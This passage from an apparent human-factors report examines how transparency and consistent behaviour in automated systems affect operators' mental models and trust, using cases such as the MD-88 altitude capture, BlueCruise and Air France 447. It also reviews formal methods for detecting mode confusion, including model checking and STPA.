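# Transparency and universality in automated systems: how interfaces shape operators' mental models, trust and error recovery

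## What transparency and universality mean for the operator of an automated system

The operator of an automated system supervises it and can intervene in it. Two properties of the system, transparency and universality, affect how well the operator can supervise it. A system is transparent to the degree that its interface shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. It is universal to the degree that the same input or situation produces the same kind of behaviour in every operating condition. An operating condition is any circumstance that can change what the automation does, such as the weather, a sensor fault or a selected setting. Research on both properties belongs mainly to human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, and many of the classic cases come from aircraft cockpits and industrial plants.

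*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) quotes at length a crew's February 1987 report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System that illustrates the operator's work. A three-engine airliner had just levelled off at 35,000 feet on autopilot. The second officer was feeding all three engines from tank number 2, yet the gauge for tank number 3 was falling. The captain sent him into the cabin to look at the wing. While he was gone, the captain noticed that the control wheel had turned to the right and told the first officer to switch off the autopilot. The aircraft then began to roll. Fuel was streaming from one wing, the load was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been holding the wings level without alerting the crew.

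The crew had to predict what the autopilot would do as the imbalance grew, decide whether to leave it in control, and correct a fault outside the autopilot. Earlier, in 1985, an engine on a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power and nobody stepped in soon enough. The autopilot compensated until it could do no more, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it.

### Bainbridge's ironies and Norman's reply

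*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why such supervision is hard. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which tends to include the abnormal cases. The operator also loses practice. An experienced process operator moves a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After enough time spent watching the automation, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. The operator also knows less about the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for this in an emergency.

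Bainbridge cites vigilance research in which people monitoring a source where little happens could not keep effective visual attention on it for more than about half an hour. Operators also cannot check the computer's decisions in real time, because the computer is there to decide better or faster than a person can. She concluded that a computer under detailed human supervision must use methods, and keep to a pace, that the operator can follow, even if its technical performance suffers somewhat. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, places her paper in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when managers, designers and regulators were calling for operators to be removed to eliminate operator error. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes an irony in her sense as a solution that increases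 the problem.

In a 1990 paper in a Royal Society journal, Norman accepted the symptoms but argued that poor feedback caused them. His best evidence is a crash that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain had become incapacitated, possibly from a heart attack. The first officer made nearly all the required callouts and got no reply, but this captain rarely answered anyway, so the first officer couldn't tell from the silence that anything was wrong. Norman then imagined the fuel leak with that flight's first officer flying by hand instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have mentioned that he was having to correct more and more. Designers don't make the autopilot report this because it can do its job without doing so.

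Three incidents and a thought experiment make poor feedback a plausible cause, but they don't show how much it contributes. Better feedback would also solve only part of the problem Bainbridge described. A display can show a crew that the autopilot is close to its limit, but it cannot restore the handling skill they need once they take over.

### Mental models, trust and reliance

An operator predicts what automation will do using a mental model, a set of beliefs about how the system works. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, describe it as working knowledge of a system's dynamics, structure and causal relationships. The model has to cover the system's modes, each a set of states in which the system behaves in one particular way. When the cruise ship Royal Majesty lost its satellite signal, its navigation system switched to dead reckoning, which extrapolates position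 from speed and heading. The electronic chart still showed the ship on its intended course. The crew followed the chart for more than 24 hours, despite lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water, until the ship ran aground. An automation surprise is an event in which automation does something its operator did not expect. It is also mode confusion if the operator had the wrong mode in mind, as this crew did.

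Situation awareness concerns the present moment. Mica Endsley described it in 1995 as perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. The second officer who saw the fuel gauge fall had perceived the problem but did not yet understand it.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an operator's attitude that the automation will help achieve his or her goals when the outcome is uncertain and the operator is vulnerable to a bad one. Trust is easily confused with reliance, which is the act of accepting the automation's output or leaving it in control, and some researchers have defined trust as a kind of behaviour. But reliance also depends on other factors, such as workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the automation on. A pilot who trusts the autopilot may still fly by hand for lack of time to engage it, and a study that inferred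 trust from behaviour would count that pilot as distrustful.

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two errors of reliance, misuse (relying on automation when one should not) and disuse (failing to rely on it when one should). As an example of misuse, Lee and See cite the pilots of an Airbus A320 who did not intervene as the autopilot flew it into a crash. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. When the automation only gives advice, researchers can count these errors. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an experiment on choosing uninhabited vehicles for missions, treats misuse as accepting incorrect advice and disuse as rejecting correct advice. Rejecting incorrect advice counts as a correct rejection.

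Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the automation can do. Resolution is how far trust changes when that capability changes. Suppose a warning system is right 90 percent of the time in clear weather and 60 percent of the time in fog, and the two conditions are equally common. An operator who expects 75 percent in all weather is right on average but has no resolution, and may rely on the system too much in fog (misuse) and too little in clear weather (disuse). Lee and See add a third quality, specificity, which describes whether trust attaches to a particular function, mode or moment, or only to the system as a whole.

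### Two senses of transparency, and a name for consistency

Engineers use the word "transparency" in two nearly opposite ways. In teleoperation, the control of machines at a distance, a transparent system lets the operator "see through" the automation, so that handling a remote object feels like handling it directly. Human factors researchers usually mean that the operator can "see into" the automation, because the interface deliberately conveys what the automation is doing, why, and what comes next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) uses this second sense, as does the rest of this report.

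Because of this ambiguity, an engineer who sets out to build "transparent" automation could in good faith build the opposite of what an operator needs. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, classify MCAS, the automatic flight-control function implicated in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, as a see-through design. They cite emails between its developers and the regulator as evidence that its invisibility was intentional. They would prefer the older word "apparency" for the seeing-into sense.

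Most sources write of consistency, regularity or predictability rather than "universality", and they tend to treat these as part of another concept. Lee and See list predictability among the performance characteristics that support trust. Endsley and colleagues (2003) define transparency as the "understandability and predictability" of a system. On that definition, a system that behaved irregularly would already count as less transparent. This is a good reason to name transparency and universality separately, so that one can ask whether a clear display makes up for irregular behaviour.

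Ford's hands-free driving system, BlueCruise, illustrates how an automated system can lack universality. It steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible for detecting hazards, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). An article on the trade site Gadget Review, *Ford's BlueCruise Fails to See Stopped Cars at Highway Speeds*, reports that BlueCruise's cruise control stops responding to stationary objects above 62 miles per hour, to prevent false braking. If so, the system would brake for a stopped car at some speeds but not at others.

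In 2024, two Fords with BlueCruise engaged hit stationary vehicles in fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, found that neither the drivers nor the automation had braked. The NTSB found that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. However, the crashes do not isolate the speed threshold as a cause. In Philadelphia, the NTSB also blamed alcohol, distraction that probably came from a phone, and driving about 27 miles per hour over the limit.

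Reliability, the share of cases that the automation gets right, is distinct from both transparency and universality. A system can make the same mistake everywhere, or always be right without anyone being able to see why. Kaltenbach and Dolgov (2017), in *On the Dual Nature of Transparency and Reliability*, note that earlier research typically confounded reliability with transparency. They varied the two separately in a simulated coffee factory, with automation that was either 65 or 95 percent reliable. Universality also needs to be varied separately from reliability.

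Four imaginary versions of the autopilot in the fuel leak show how a system can have either transparency or universality without the other. Each version can counter a weight imbalance up to some limit.

| | The display shows the correction in use and the limit | The display shows neither |
|---|---|---|
| **The limit is the same in every condition** | The crew can watch the margin shrink, and knows what happens at zero. | The crew can learn the limit in training, but cannot see how close it is. |
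| **The limit changes between conditions** | The crew can see the present margin, but must keep checking it, because the last flight is a poor guide. | The crew can neither see the margin nor carry over what it learned before. |

The real autopilot probably belongs at the top right. Judging by Norman's account, it did the same thing throughout and showed almost nothing. Its steadiness helped conceal the leak. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by cancelling each deviation, so that no trend appears until it is too late to control. The version at the bottom left is visible but irregular, and the crew must read and interpret a display when they may have little attention to spare.

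Some irregularities are also easier to learn than others. Lee and See cite experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large constant error did, and others in which people went on relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. A crew can learn to expect a limit that always drops in one particular mode, but not one that changes for no visible reason.

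### From design to recovery: a chain of hypotheses

These ideas form a causal chain. Regular behaviour and an informative display give operators an accurate mental model, which lets them match their trust to the system's capability. Both the model and this matched trust help them notice and correct errors. The chain combines proposals from several authors, and any one link could fail even if the others hold.

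Norman claims that people build their mental models entirely from what the system, its environment and their instructions make available. If he is right, operators cannot model behaviour that stays hidden, and what they learn in one condition applies less widely when behaviour changes between conditions. Operators with a better display or a more regular system should then predict the automation's actions more accurately, including in conditions they have not met before. This prediction fails if people do not take in what is in front of them. Norman saw this happen while writing the paper, in an informal rerun of the fuel leak in a NASA Boeing 727 simulator. The second officer had read the report of the original incident but, like the second officer in that incident, missed the turned control wheel, which was visible but not very noticeable.

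An accurate model should in turn improve trust, because it tells the operator where the automation is likely to do badly. Lee and See sort the useful information into performance (what the automation does, and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They cite work on decision aids for air traffic controllers in which training on how reliability varied by situation made trust more appropriate. But Lee and Seppelt report that trust lags behind changes in performance, stays low for some time after a period of poor performance, and sometimes depends on the colours and layout of the interface. An operator could understand a system well and still trust it too much or too little, so a fair test has to measure understanding and trust separately.

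The remaining link is to error recovery, which means detecting that something has gone wrong, finding out what, and returning the system to a safe state. van de Merwe and colleagues reason that, "at least theoretically", an operator who can see into the automation should judge its performance better and know when to take over. One reason for caution is that an explanation can persuade as well as inform. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites earlier experiments in which more transparency made participants more willing to agree with automated advice, and one in which they rejected less of the incorrect advice.

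Good automation may also make its supervisor less attentive. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an "automation conundrum", in which the more reliable and robust the automation is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman wrote that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors come to expect it to work. Universality could plausibly have a similar effect, since behaviour that never varies gives an operator little reason to monitor it. Consistent behaviour would then improve the operator's mental model while weakening their monitoring, and an experiment would have to measure both to find out which effect is larger.

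## Finding the conditions in which the automation behaves differently

A designer can look for irregular behaviour before anyone operates the system, using only its specification. The designer describes the system as states and the moves between them, searches this description for features known to confuse operators, measures which irregularities operators are most likely to miss, and compares the system's behaviour with what an operator would expect. Operators are left to discover in service any irregularities the designer misses. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) cites a 1999 Australian survey of 1,268 pilots, in which 73 percent of respondents had at some point inadvertently selected a wrong mode and 61 percent agreed that some things about the automation still surprised them.

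### Describing the system as a state machine

The automation is usually described as a finite state machine, which has a list of states, a list of events, and a transition table that gives the next state for each combination of state and event. Some events are operator actions, such as pressing a button. Others happen without the operator, as when an aircraft nears its target altitude or a sensor fails.

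Most of the skill in modelling an automated system lies in deciding what to leave out. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, points out that an analyst studying how an autopilot levels off needs to know only whether the aircraft is near its target altitude, not the altitude itself. Similarly, a model of Ford's BlueCruise could replace speed with a yes-or-no variable for whether the car is above the reported threshold for stationary objects. But the analyst has to know about the threshold already. If the specification omits it, the model will too, and the audit won't find it.

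Finding these conditions is slow when the specification is written in plain English. In the thesis *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez (2000) modelled an airliner's vertical flight control system, based on a version of the MD-11's. The source document did not separate the modes that control the aircraft from those shown on the displays. Each part of the finished model was readable, but keeping an accurate picture of the whole in mind was "challenging, if not impossible", and pilots have to supervise such a system without the specification in front of them.

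Specifications also have gaps. In *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, Byrnes and Sturton modeled the international standard for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed or at a set distance from the car in front. One of the model's seven modes, Hold, applies when the car has stopped behind another stopped car. The standard allows the system to leave Hold automatically but does not specify when or to which mode it should switch, so the model includes every transition the wording permits.

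### Six features to search for

In 1997 Nancy Leveson and colleagues identified six design features that can lead to mode confusion. In the conference paper *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues looked for these features in a flight management system that they had based on a pilot's guide to the MD-11 and partly made up.

The first feature is an ambiguous interface, in which the same input has different meanings in different modes, or the same output can indicate several conditions. In Rodriguez's example, a user believes a word processor is in insert mode when it is in command mode, so the letters they type act as commands.

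Inconsistent behaviour is the most direct failure of universality. In *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, Butler, Miller and colleagues describe the crash of an Airbus A330 at Toulouse in June 1994, during a test flight with a simulated engine failure. The autopilot unexpectedly changed to altitude-acquisition mode, the only mode that did not limit how steeply the aircraft could point up or down (pitch protection). Rodriguez and colleagues' flight management system is a milder case. When the aircraft descends more than five knots too fast, the message "ADD DRAG" appears and the pilot must apply the speed brakes. When it is too slow, "REDUCE DRAG" appears, which looks like the matching instruction but requires no action from the pilot. The system adds thrust by itself once the speed is ten knots below target.

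The same imaginary system has an indirect mode transition, a change of mode that the operator did not command. If the aircraft is still flying faster than its speed limit when it is 750 feet above the altitude where that limit applies, the system enters an overspeed mode, stops the descent and levels off. It resumes the descent once the speed is three knots below the limit. This is also an example of missing feedback, because the pilot sees a message about the speed limit appear and later disappear, but the panel that announces modes doesn't change at any point.

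Limits on operator authority restrict what the operator can make the system do. Designers usually add them to keep the system out of a dangerous state, but Joshi and colleagues note that such a limit can also block a manoeuvre needed in an emergency, and that pilots may count on a limit that is not in effect. A related problem is that the system may ignore a command. Suppose a driver presses the cancel button of an adaptive cruise control just as the car in front slows down. The standard that Byrnes and Sturton examined does not specify whether the system should go to standby, as the driver wants, or start following the slower car.

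The last feature is an unintended side effect, where an action does what the operator wanted but also something else. For example, entering a new target value may also change the mode, which is what went wrong in the MD-88 case described below.

Joshi and colleagues call the link between these features and mode confusion the "basic premise" of their approach, and cite field studies by Nadine Sarter and David Woods in support. The premise is reasonable, but a match is a reason to review the design, not proof of a fault. Automation that never changed mode on its own would be of little use, and some side effects are convenient, as when selecting one of a system's functions also switches the system on.

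Searching by hand is unreliable for large systems, so several groups have used software. Butler and colleagues had a theorem prover try to prove a statement that was probably false, then read the exceptions off the failed proof. To find indirect mode changes in a flight guidance system, which calculates the pitch and roll commands for an aircraft, they tried to prove that the mode never changes without crew input. One exception was an overspeed while the flight director (the display of guidance cues) is off, which switches the flight director on and puts the aircraft into two default modes. The definitions used in such searches can be crude. Butler and colleagues defined an ignored command as one that changes no mode, so turning a dial that correctly adjusts a target speed would count as an ignored command.

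Joshi and colleagues took this further on a similar system. They listed nineteen known ways of entering Roll mode, a default that pilots never select directly, and then tried to prove that there were no others. The proof failed twice, and the final list had twenty-one entries. None was surprising in retrospect, but people who knew the specification well had not listed them all.

Joshi and colleagues also worked out how every switch affects every part of the system's state, then checked whether the pilot could see all the information needed to predict the result. The flight director switch failed this check. Pressing it turns off the mode display in some states but not others, depending partly on whether the other pilot's flight director is on. The pilot can only tell by looking across at the other pilot's display. They doubted that this case would confuse many crews, but the same procedure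 would find worse ones.

### Measuring how easy an exception is to miss

A long list of inconsistencies needs sorting by risk. In *Automatic critiques of interface modes*, Gow, Thimbleby and Cairns assume that users learn an interface by generalising from experience. Users are unlikely to learn a rule that holds in only a few states, and a rule that holds in every state has no exceptions for them to miss. The risky rules are those that almost always hold, because users learn the rule and not the exceptions.

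Their test compares two sets of states. Let A be the states in which the user expects some behaviour, and B the states in which the system really behaves that way. A is a near subset of B if some of A lies outside B and

|A∩B| / |A| ≥ ρ

The left-hand side is the share of A's states in which the expectation is correct. The designer chooses the threshold ρ, which should be a little below 1.

In an invented example, a control panel has a green light that is on in 50 states. The cancel button returns the system to standby in 48 of them and does something else in the other two. The score is 48/50, or 0.96, so a designer who had set ρ at 0.95 would get a warning. Operators will learn that cancel means standby whenever the green light is on, and will be surprised in the two exceptional states. (The section "Building and checking the operator's mental model" explains why people forget exceptions.)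 If the button returned the system to standby in only 25 of the 50 states, the score would be 0.5 and the designer would get no warning, even though the button would be less consistent. The test therefore detects rare exceptions that can surprise operators, and a low score does not indicate universality.

Gow and colleagues distinguish action modes, in which an action has a particular effect, from indicator modes, in which the interface gives a particular signal. The operator's error also depends on which kind of mode A is. In the example, A is an indicator mode, and the operator sees the light and wrongly trusts the button. If instead cancel works in 50 states and the light is on in only 48 of them, an operator may take an unlit light to mean that cancel won't work, and will be wrong in two states.

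Designers already know their indicator modes, but the action modes are implicit in the transition table. Gow and colleagues built a prototype tool, MAUI, to find them. It represents each button as a matrix that records which state leads to which, so multiplying two matrices gives the effect of pressing two buttons in turn. A set of states in which two sequences of presses have the same effect is a potential action mode. The number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, and the tool can return too many modes to review unless the designer sets a minimum size.

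The score counts every state equally, regardless of how often users are in it or how dangerous it is. Gow and colleagues suggest weighting each state by the time users spend in it. If the two exceptional states took up a fifth of the operator's time, the weighted score would be 0.80 instead of 0.96, and operators would probably learn the exceptions quickly. The unweighted score also depends on how finely the analyst divides up the system. Splitting one of the two exceptional states into five would lower it to 48/54, or 0.89, without changing the panel's behaviour. A redesign could also raise the score but make the interface worse, by replacing three harmless inconsistencies with two harmful ones.

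Byrnes and Sturton added a measure of danger. They first searched their cruise-control model for four kinds of flaw. Their test for inconsistent behaviour is close to a formal definition of universality from the driver's seat. It runs two copies of the system side by side and requires that

if m₁ = m₂, u₁ = u₂, e₁ = e₂ and v₁ = v₂, then m₁′ = m₂′

Here m is the current mode, u the driver's input, e the input from the environment, v whatever system variables the driver can see (in this model, only the speed), and m′ the next mode. If two copies of the system look identical to the driver and receive identical inputs, they must enter the same next mode. A violation means the outcome depends on something hidden, such as an internal timer. The stricter test for operator authority requires the same driver input in the same mode to have the same result regardless of traffic.

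They then simulated a driver who has the wrong mode in mind, does what would be right in that mode, and corrects the mistake 1.5 seconds later. They counted a flaw as dangerous if, from some starting conditions, this driver would crash and an unconfused driver would not.

| Flaw | Violations | Potentially dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Next mode left undetermined | 46 | 24 |
| Inconsistent behaviour | 38 | 12 |
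| Limit on operator authority | 8 | 8 |
| Indirect mode change | 24 | 18 |
| Total | 116 | 62 |

The rarest flaw was dangerous every time, while fewer than a third of the inconsistencies were dangerous, so ranking the flaws by frequency would have given a designer the wrong priorities. The figures depend on the eight traffic scenarios, in which the cars start only 4.5 metres apart and drive at up to 40 metres per second. They also describe the standard rather than any particular car. Each manufacturer has to settle the 46 undetermined cases, but two manufacturers could settle them differently, and a driver who changed cars would then meet an inconsistency that neither car has alone.

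### Comparing the machine with the pilot's expectations: the MD-88

The near-subset test assumes very little about operators except that they tend to generalise. Rushby proposed writing the operator's mental model as a second state machine, running it alongside the automation's, and having a computer search exhaustively for any sequence of events after which the two differ. This kind of search is called model checking. Test pilots in a simulator behave more like real pilots than any such model does, but they can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences.

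His example comes from a NASA study, reported by Everett Palmer, in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew was flying level at 2,100 feet when it received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet as the target, which armed the altitude capture, the function that makes the autopilot stop climbing at the target. He also selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. Soon after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot automatically entered a mode called ALT CAP, which levels the aircraft off smoothly, and this disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This returned the autopilot to vertical speed mode, with nothing set to stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain remarked as the aircraft passed its assigned altitude.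 He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

The only sign of this vulnerability in the autopilot was that one window on the mode panel changed from "ALT" to blank. Turning the same wheel a second earlier would have changed only the rate of climb.

Rushby described the autopilot with two variables. The first, pitch_mode, has four values: vertical speed, indicated air speed (a climb at constant air speed), altitude capture and altitude hold. The second, capture_armed, is true or false. Six events can change these variables. The pilot can select vertical speed, air speed or altitude hold, or press the button that arms and disarms the capture, and the aircraft can come near the target altitude or reach it.

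The idealised pilot needs just one more variable, ideal_capture, which is true when the pilot believes that the autopilot will stop at the target. This pilot thinks that the capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft arrives or the pilot cancels it. Coming near the target changes nothing in this mental model, because the pilot regards ALT CAP as a detail of how the autopilot levels off. Rushby then stated an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach:

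ideal_capture = (capture_armed or pitch_mode = altitude capture)

The invariant is that the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the target if and only if it will. The aircraft will stop there if the capture is armed or the autopilot is already levelling off. The search program, Murφ, took 0.24 seconds to find a sequence that breaks the invariant.

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects a capture | Invariant |
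|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | Holds |
| Pilot arms the capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Holds |
| Aircraft comes near the target | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Holds |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | Fails |

This is the captain's mistake in its simplest form. Leveson and Palmer had already found the problem by examining a formal specification by hand, and had proposed a repair in which the capture stays armed until the autopilot enters altitude hold. Rushby added the repair to his model, ran the search again and found a new surprise. If the pilot arms the capture and then selects altitude hold during the climb, the repaired autopilot disarms the capture while the pilot still expects it. Leveson and Palmer's specification has the same problem, which their analysis did not mention, although they had warned that the repair might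 conflict with other goals of the system.

Rushby's next version suspends the capture during altitude hold instead of disarming it, which produced a third surprise. A pilot can cancel the capture by pressing the capture button a second time while the aircraft is still far from the target. Once the autopilot is in ALT CAP, the same press disarms the capture function, but the aircraft levels off anyway. Rushby saw no obvious best solution and, for simplicity, made the autopilot ignore the button in ALT CAP. The search then covered all seven reachable states and found no disagreement.

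That last result is somewhat suspect. Ignored commands are a recognised source of mode confusion, and the search found no error only because Rushby applied the new rule to the pilot's model as well as the autopilot's. The idealised pilot, who at first did not need to know about ALT CAP, now has to know that the button does nothing in that mode. A pilot who did not know this would press the button and expect the climb to continue past the target.

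The method can also model imperfect pilots. Rushby added an event called "whoops", which flips the pilot's belief at random moments, and the search found many errors. He then added a light that is on whenever the capture is armed and had the pilot check it before every action. After these changes, the pilot's belief was correct after each of the pilot's own actions. Designers can also derive the display from the state model, as "Choosing what the interface must show" explains.

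Rushby knew about the incident before he built the model, and he didn't know whether the model matched the real autopilot, so finding the original fault shows only that the method works on a known case. The faults in the repairs are better evidence for the method, because nobody had planted them and the search found them in a model with just two machine variables.

### What the comparison depends on

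The weakest part of the method is the assumed mental model. Rushby argues that it need not be psychologically accurate, because the aim is to find designs that violate natural expectations, and training materials or human factors specialists can supply those expectations. This is a good defence of the faults that a search finds, but a clean result applies only to operators who hold the assumed model. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) watched and interviewed drivers using different driver-assistance systems. They found mode confusion and other errors regardless of the interface, and drivers' preconceptions about the systems were a major cause. An analyst who had taken the mental model from the manual would probably have missed these preconceptions. Rushby acknowledges that the method also leaves out problems of attention and the difficulty of recalling the right model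 at the right time.

One way to learn the operator's mental model is to ask. Bredereke's *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* describes a study of Rolland, a robotic wheelchair, in which researchers interviewed a user to obtain the mental model and worked out the wheelchair's real behaviour from its program code. Their comparison of the two is less strict than Rushby's invariant. It counts a mismatch as mode confusion only if the wheelchair, as the user perceives it, can do or refuse something that the mental model rules out, so a belief can be vague as long as it isn't wrong. Cui's *A Formal Approach to the Analysis of Human-Machine Interaction with Fuzzy Logic* represents that vagueness directly, using state machines based on fuzzy logic.

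More recent work derives the model of the operator from simulations of human thinking. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) describes a procedure that learns a finite state machine from a cognitive architecture, a general computer model of how people think, and uses it to design a controller that shares control with the human. The procedure tests both in simulation and corrects the learned model or the controller after each failure. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) translates cognitive models into state machines and checks whether they reach their goals and stop, which are more basic properties than agreement with an autopilot. Both approaches replace an analyst's guess about the operator with a more systematic one, but someone still has to compare it with real operators.

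A second limitation is that the search needs a finite, manageable number of states. Rushby considered tens of millions routine even in 2002, and a coarse model often suffices. His own model allows physically impossible sequences, such as arriving at an altitude before coming near it. This occasionally causes a false alarm, but if the loose model has no surprises, a stricter version with fewer possible sequences has none either. Quantities that vary continuously are harder to model, and Byrnes and Sturton needed a separate tool for the movement of the cars.

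### Hazard analysis without a full state model

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a less detailed way to look for the same problems. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that the method allows for accidents in which no component has failed, because components can interact unsafely. This suits the MD-88 case, in which the autopilot worked as designed. The analyst first decides which losses to prevent, then draws the system as a set of human and automatic controllers, with the actions each can take and the feedback each receives. The analyst then identifies which control actions would be unsafe in some circumstances, works out why a controller might take them anyway, and writes requirements to prevent this.

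Thomas (2018) describes each controller as having a process model, a set of beliefs that it forms from feedback and other information and uses to choose its actions. In the MD-88 climb, the unsafe action would be to select vertical speed while the autopilot is levelling off. The captain might do so believing that the capture is still armed, and could go on believing it because the only contrary feedback is a window that goes blank. A designer could require the autopilot to announce the loss of the capture or to keep the capture armed. Thomas notes that engineers can do this kind of analysis before a simulator or detailed model exists, which is earlier than Rushby's method allows.

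*System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts STPA to mode confusion and applies it to the autopilot of the Boeing 777. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies STPA outside aviation, to a robot that assists with breast imaging. It lists causes that STPA commonly considers for human operators, including missing, late or unclear feedback, inaccurate mental models, and errors in procedures or instructions. A state machine of the robot would not normally include errors in procedures or instructions.

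STPA is not exhaustive, because its results depend on what the analysts think of. People who knew the system well overlooked two of the twenty-one ways into Roll mode, which suggests that analysts will miss things. It makes sense to use STPA first to find the interactions that matter, and then to build a state model of those parts of the system and search it completely.

Neither method transfers easily to a system that has learned its behaviour from data. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts STPA to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. For conventional systems the steps of the analysis correspond clearly to engineered parts, but for a trained neural network the analyst has to reinterpret them. The first step of the audit is already difficult, because such a network has no readable table of modes and transitions. An analyst can look for the conditions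 in which its behaviour changes by running the system in many situations, but this checks only the situations tried.

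## Deciding which differences to remove, keep or announce

An audit gives the designer a list of inconsistencies, most of which have a purpose. BlueCruise's reported 62-mile-per-hour cutoff for stationary objects, for instance, is meant to prevent false braking. For each difference, the designer can make the behaviour uniform, move the boundary to a condition the operator can see, require the operator's consent to the change, or keep the difference and announce it.

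### What each option costs

Uniform behaviour is easiest for operators because they have only one rule to learn, without exceptions. Certification rules on predictable behaviour also favour uniformity, as "Designing for the detection of failures and recovery from them" explains. A study by Vakil and Hansman, summarised in Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019), offers some support. They counted the independent paths through the automated systems of four Boeing airliners and surveyed 93 pilots. The mode transitions with extremely high path counts were the ones that pilots found problematic. This doesn't prove that removing paths would help, since complicated transitions may also tend to happen at busy moments.

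Making a system behave uniformly reduces its performance. If BlueCruise responded to stationary objects at every speed, it would brake falsely more often. If it never responded to them, drivers would lose the protection it now gives below 62 mph. It could also refuse to operate above 62 mph, but then drivers could not use it at normal motorway speeds.

Sometimes the designer can avoid this drawback, because a machine can behave uniformly for the operator even when its internal rules vary. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, known as the angle of attack, is too steep. On the Airbus A330, the angle that triggers the stall warning gets smaller as the aircraft flies faster. The French air accident investigation authority, the BEA, explains that this makes the warning sound before the shaking that accompanies an approaching stall. With a single fixed angle, the warning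 would come too late in cruise or too early on approach. The threshold has to vary so that "STALL" means the same thing to the pilot at every speed.

Moving the boundary keeps the difference but ties it to something the operator already notices. For example, BlueCruise could end hands-free driving at 62 miles per hour, so that drivers had to take the wheel at the moment the system stopped responding to stationary cars. They would lose hands-free steering at speeds where it works well, and they would still need to know what else had changed. Gawron describes a wind-shear warning on the DC-9 that is suppressed for seven seconds while the flaps extend. Crews know when they are extending the flaps, but nothing about doing so suggests that a warning is unavailable. In July 1994 an aircraft crashed at Charlotte after it met severe wind shear at 275 feet with its flaps extending.

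If a change requires consent, operators know about it because they have just approved it. But consent takes time, and people who approve the same request many times a day may stop reading it. Asking for consent is also useless when the capability is already gone, such as when the sun has blinded a car's camera.

Announcing a difference appeals to engineers because it preserves all the benefits of adapting to conditions. But the operator must then notice the message, understand it and recall what it implies, often just when something else has gone wrong. The system must also be able to detect that it has crossed the boundary.

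### Air France 447: a protection that disappeared and a warning that came and went

On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also changed from "normal law" to "alternate law", a different set of rules for turning a pilot's stick movements into movements of the aircraft. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

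In normal law the computers limit the angle of attack, so the aircraft will not stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law removes that protection, so the same input can cause a stall. The pilot flying made repeated nose-up inputs, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The BEA considers it possible that he did not fully understand the change of law and shared "the common belief that the aeroplane could not stall".

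The designers could hardly have made this behaviour uniform, because the computers had just rejected the air data that they needed. For the same reason, the crew had no choice to approve or refuse. The change could only be announced, and it was announced poorly. The message for alternate law was "PROT LOST", although protection against excessive load on the airframe remained. Nothing clearly showed which version of alternate law was active. Several systems had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but each reported only the effect on its own functions, such as the autopilot disconnecting. The crew saw a rapid succession of messages, none of which identified the underlying fault.

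The stall warning had a less defensible exception. When all three measured airspeeds fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stopped. The rule had a sensible basis: the sensors need enough airflow to give a valid reading, and a bad reading could set off a false warning. An airliner in flight almost never shows less than 60 knots, so this is the kind of rare exception that the near-subset test looks for. (Asiana Flight 214, which "Building and checking the operator's mental model" covers, involved a rare exception in an autothrottle.)

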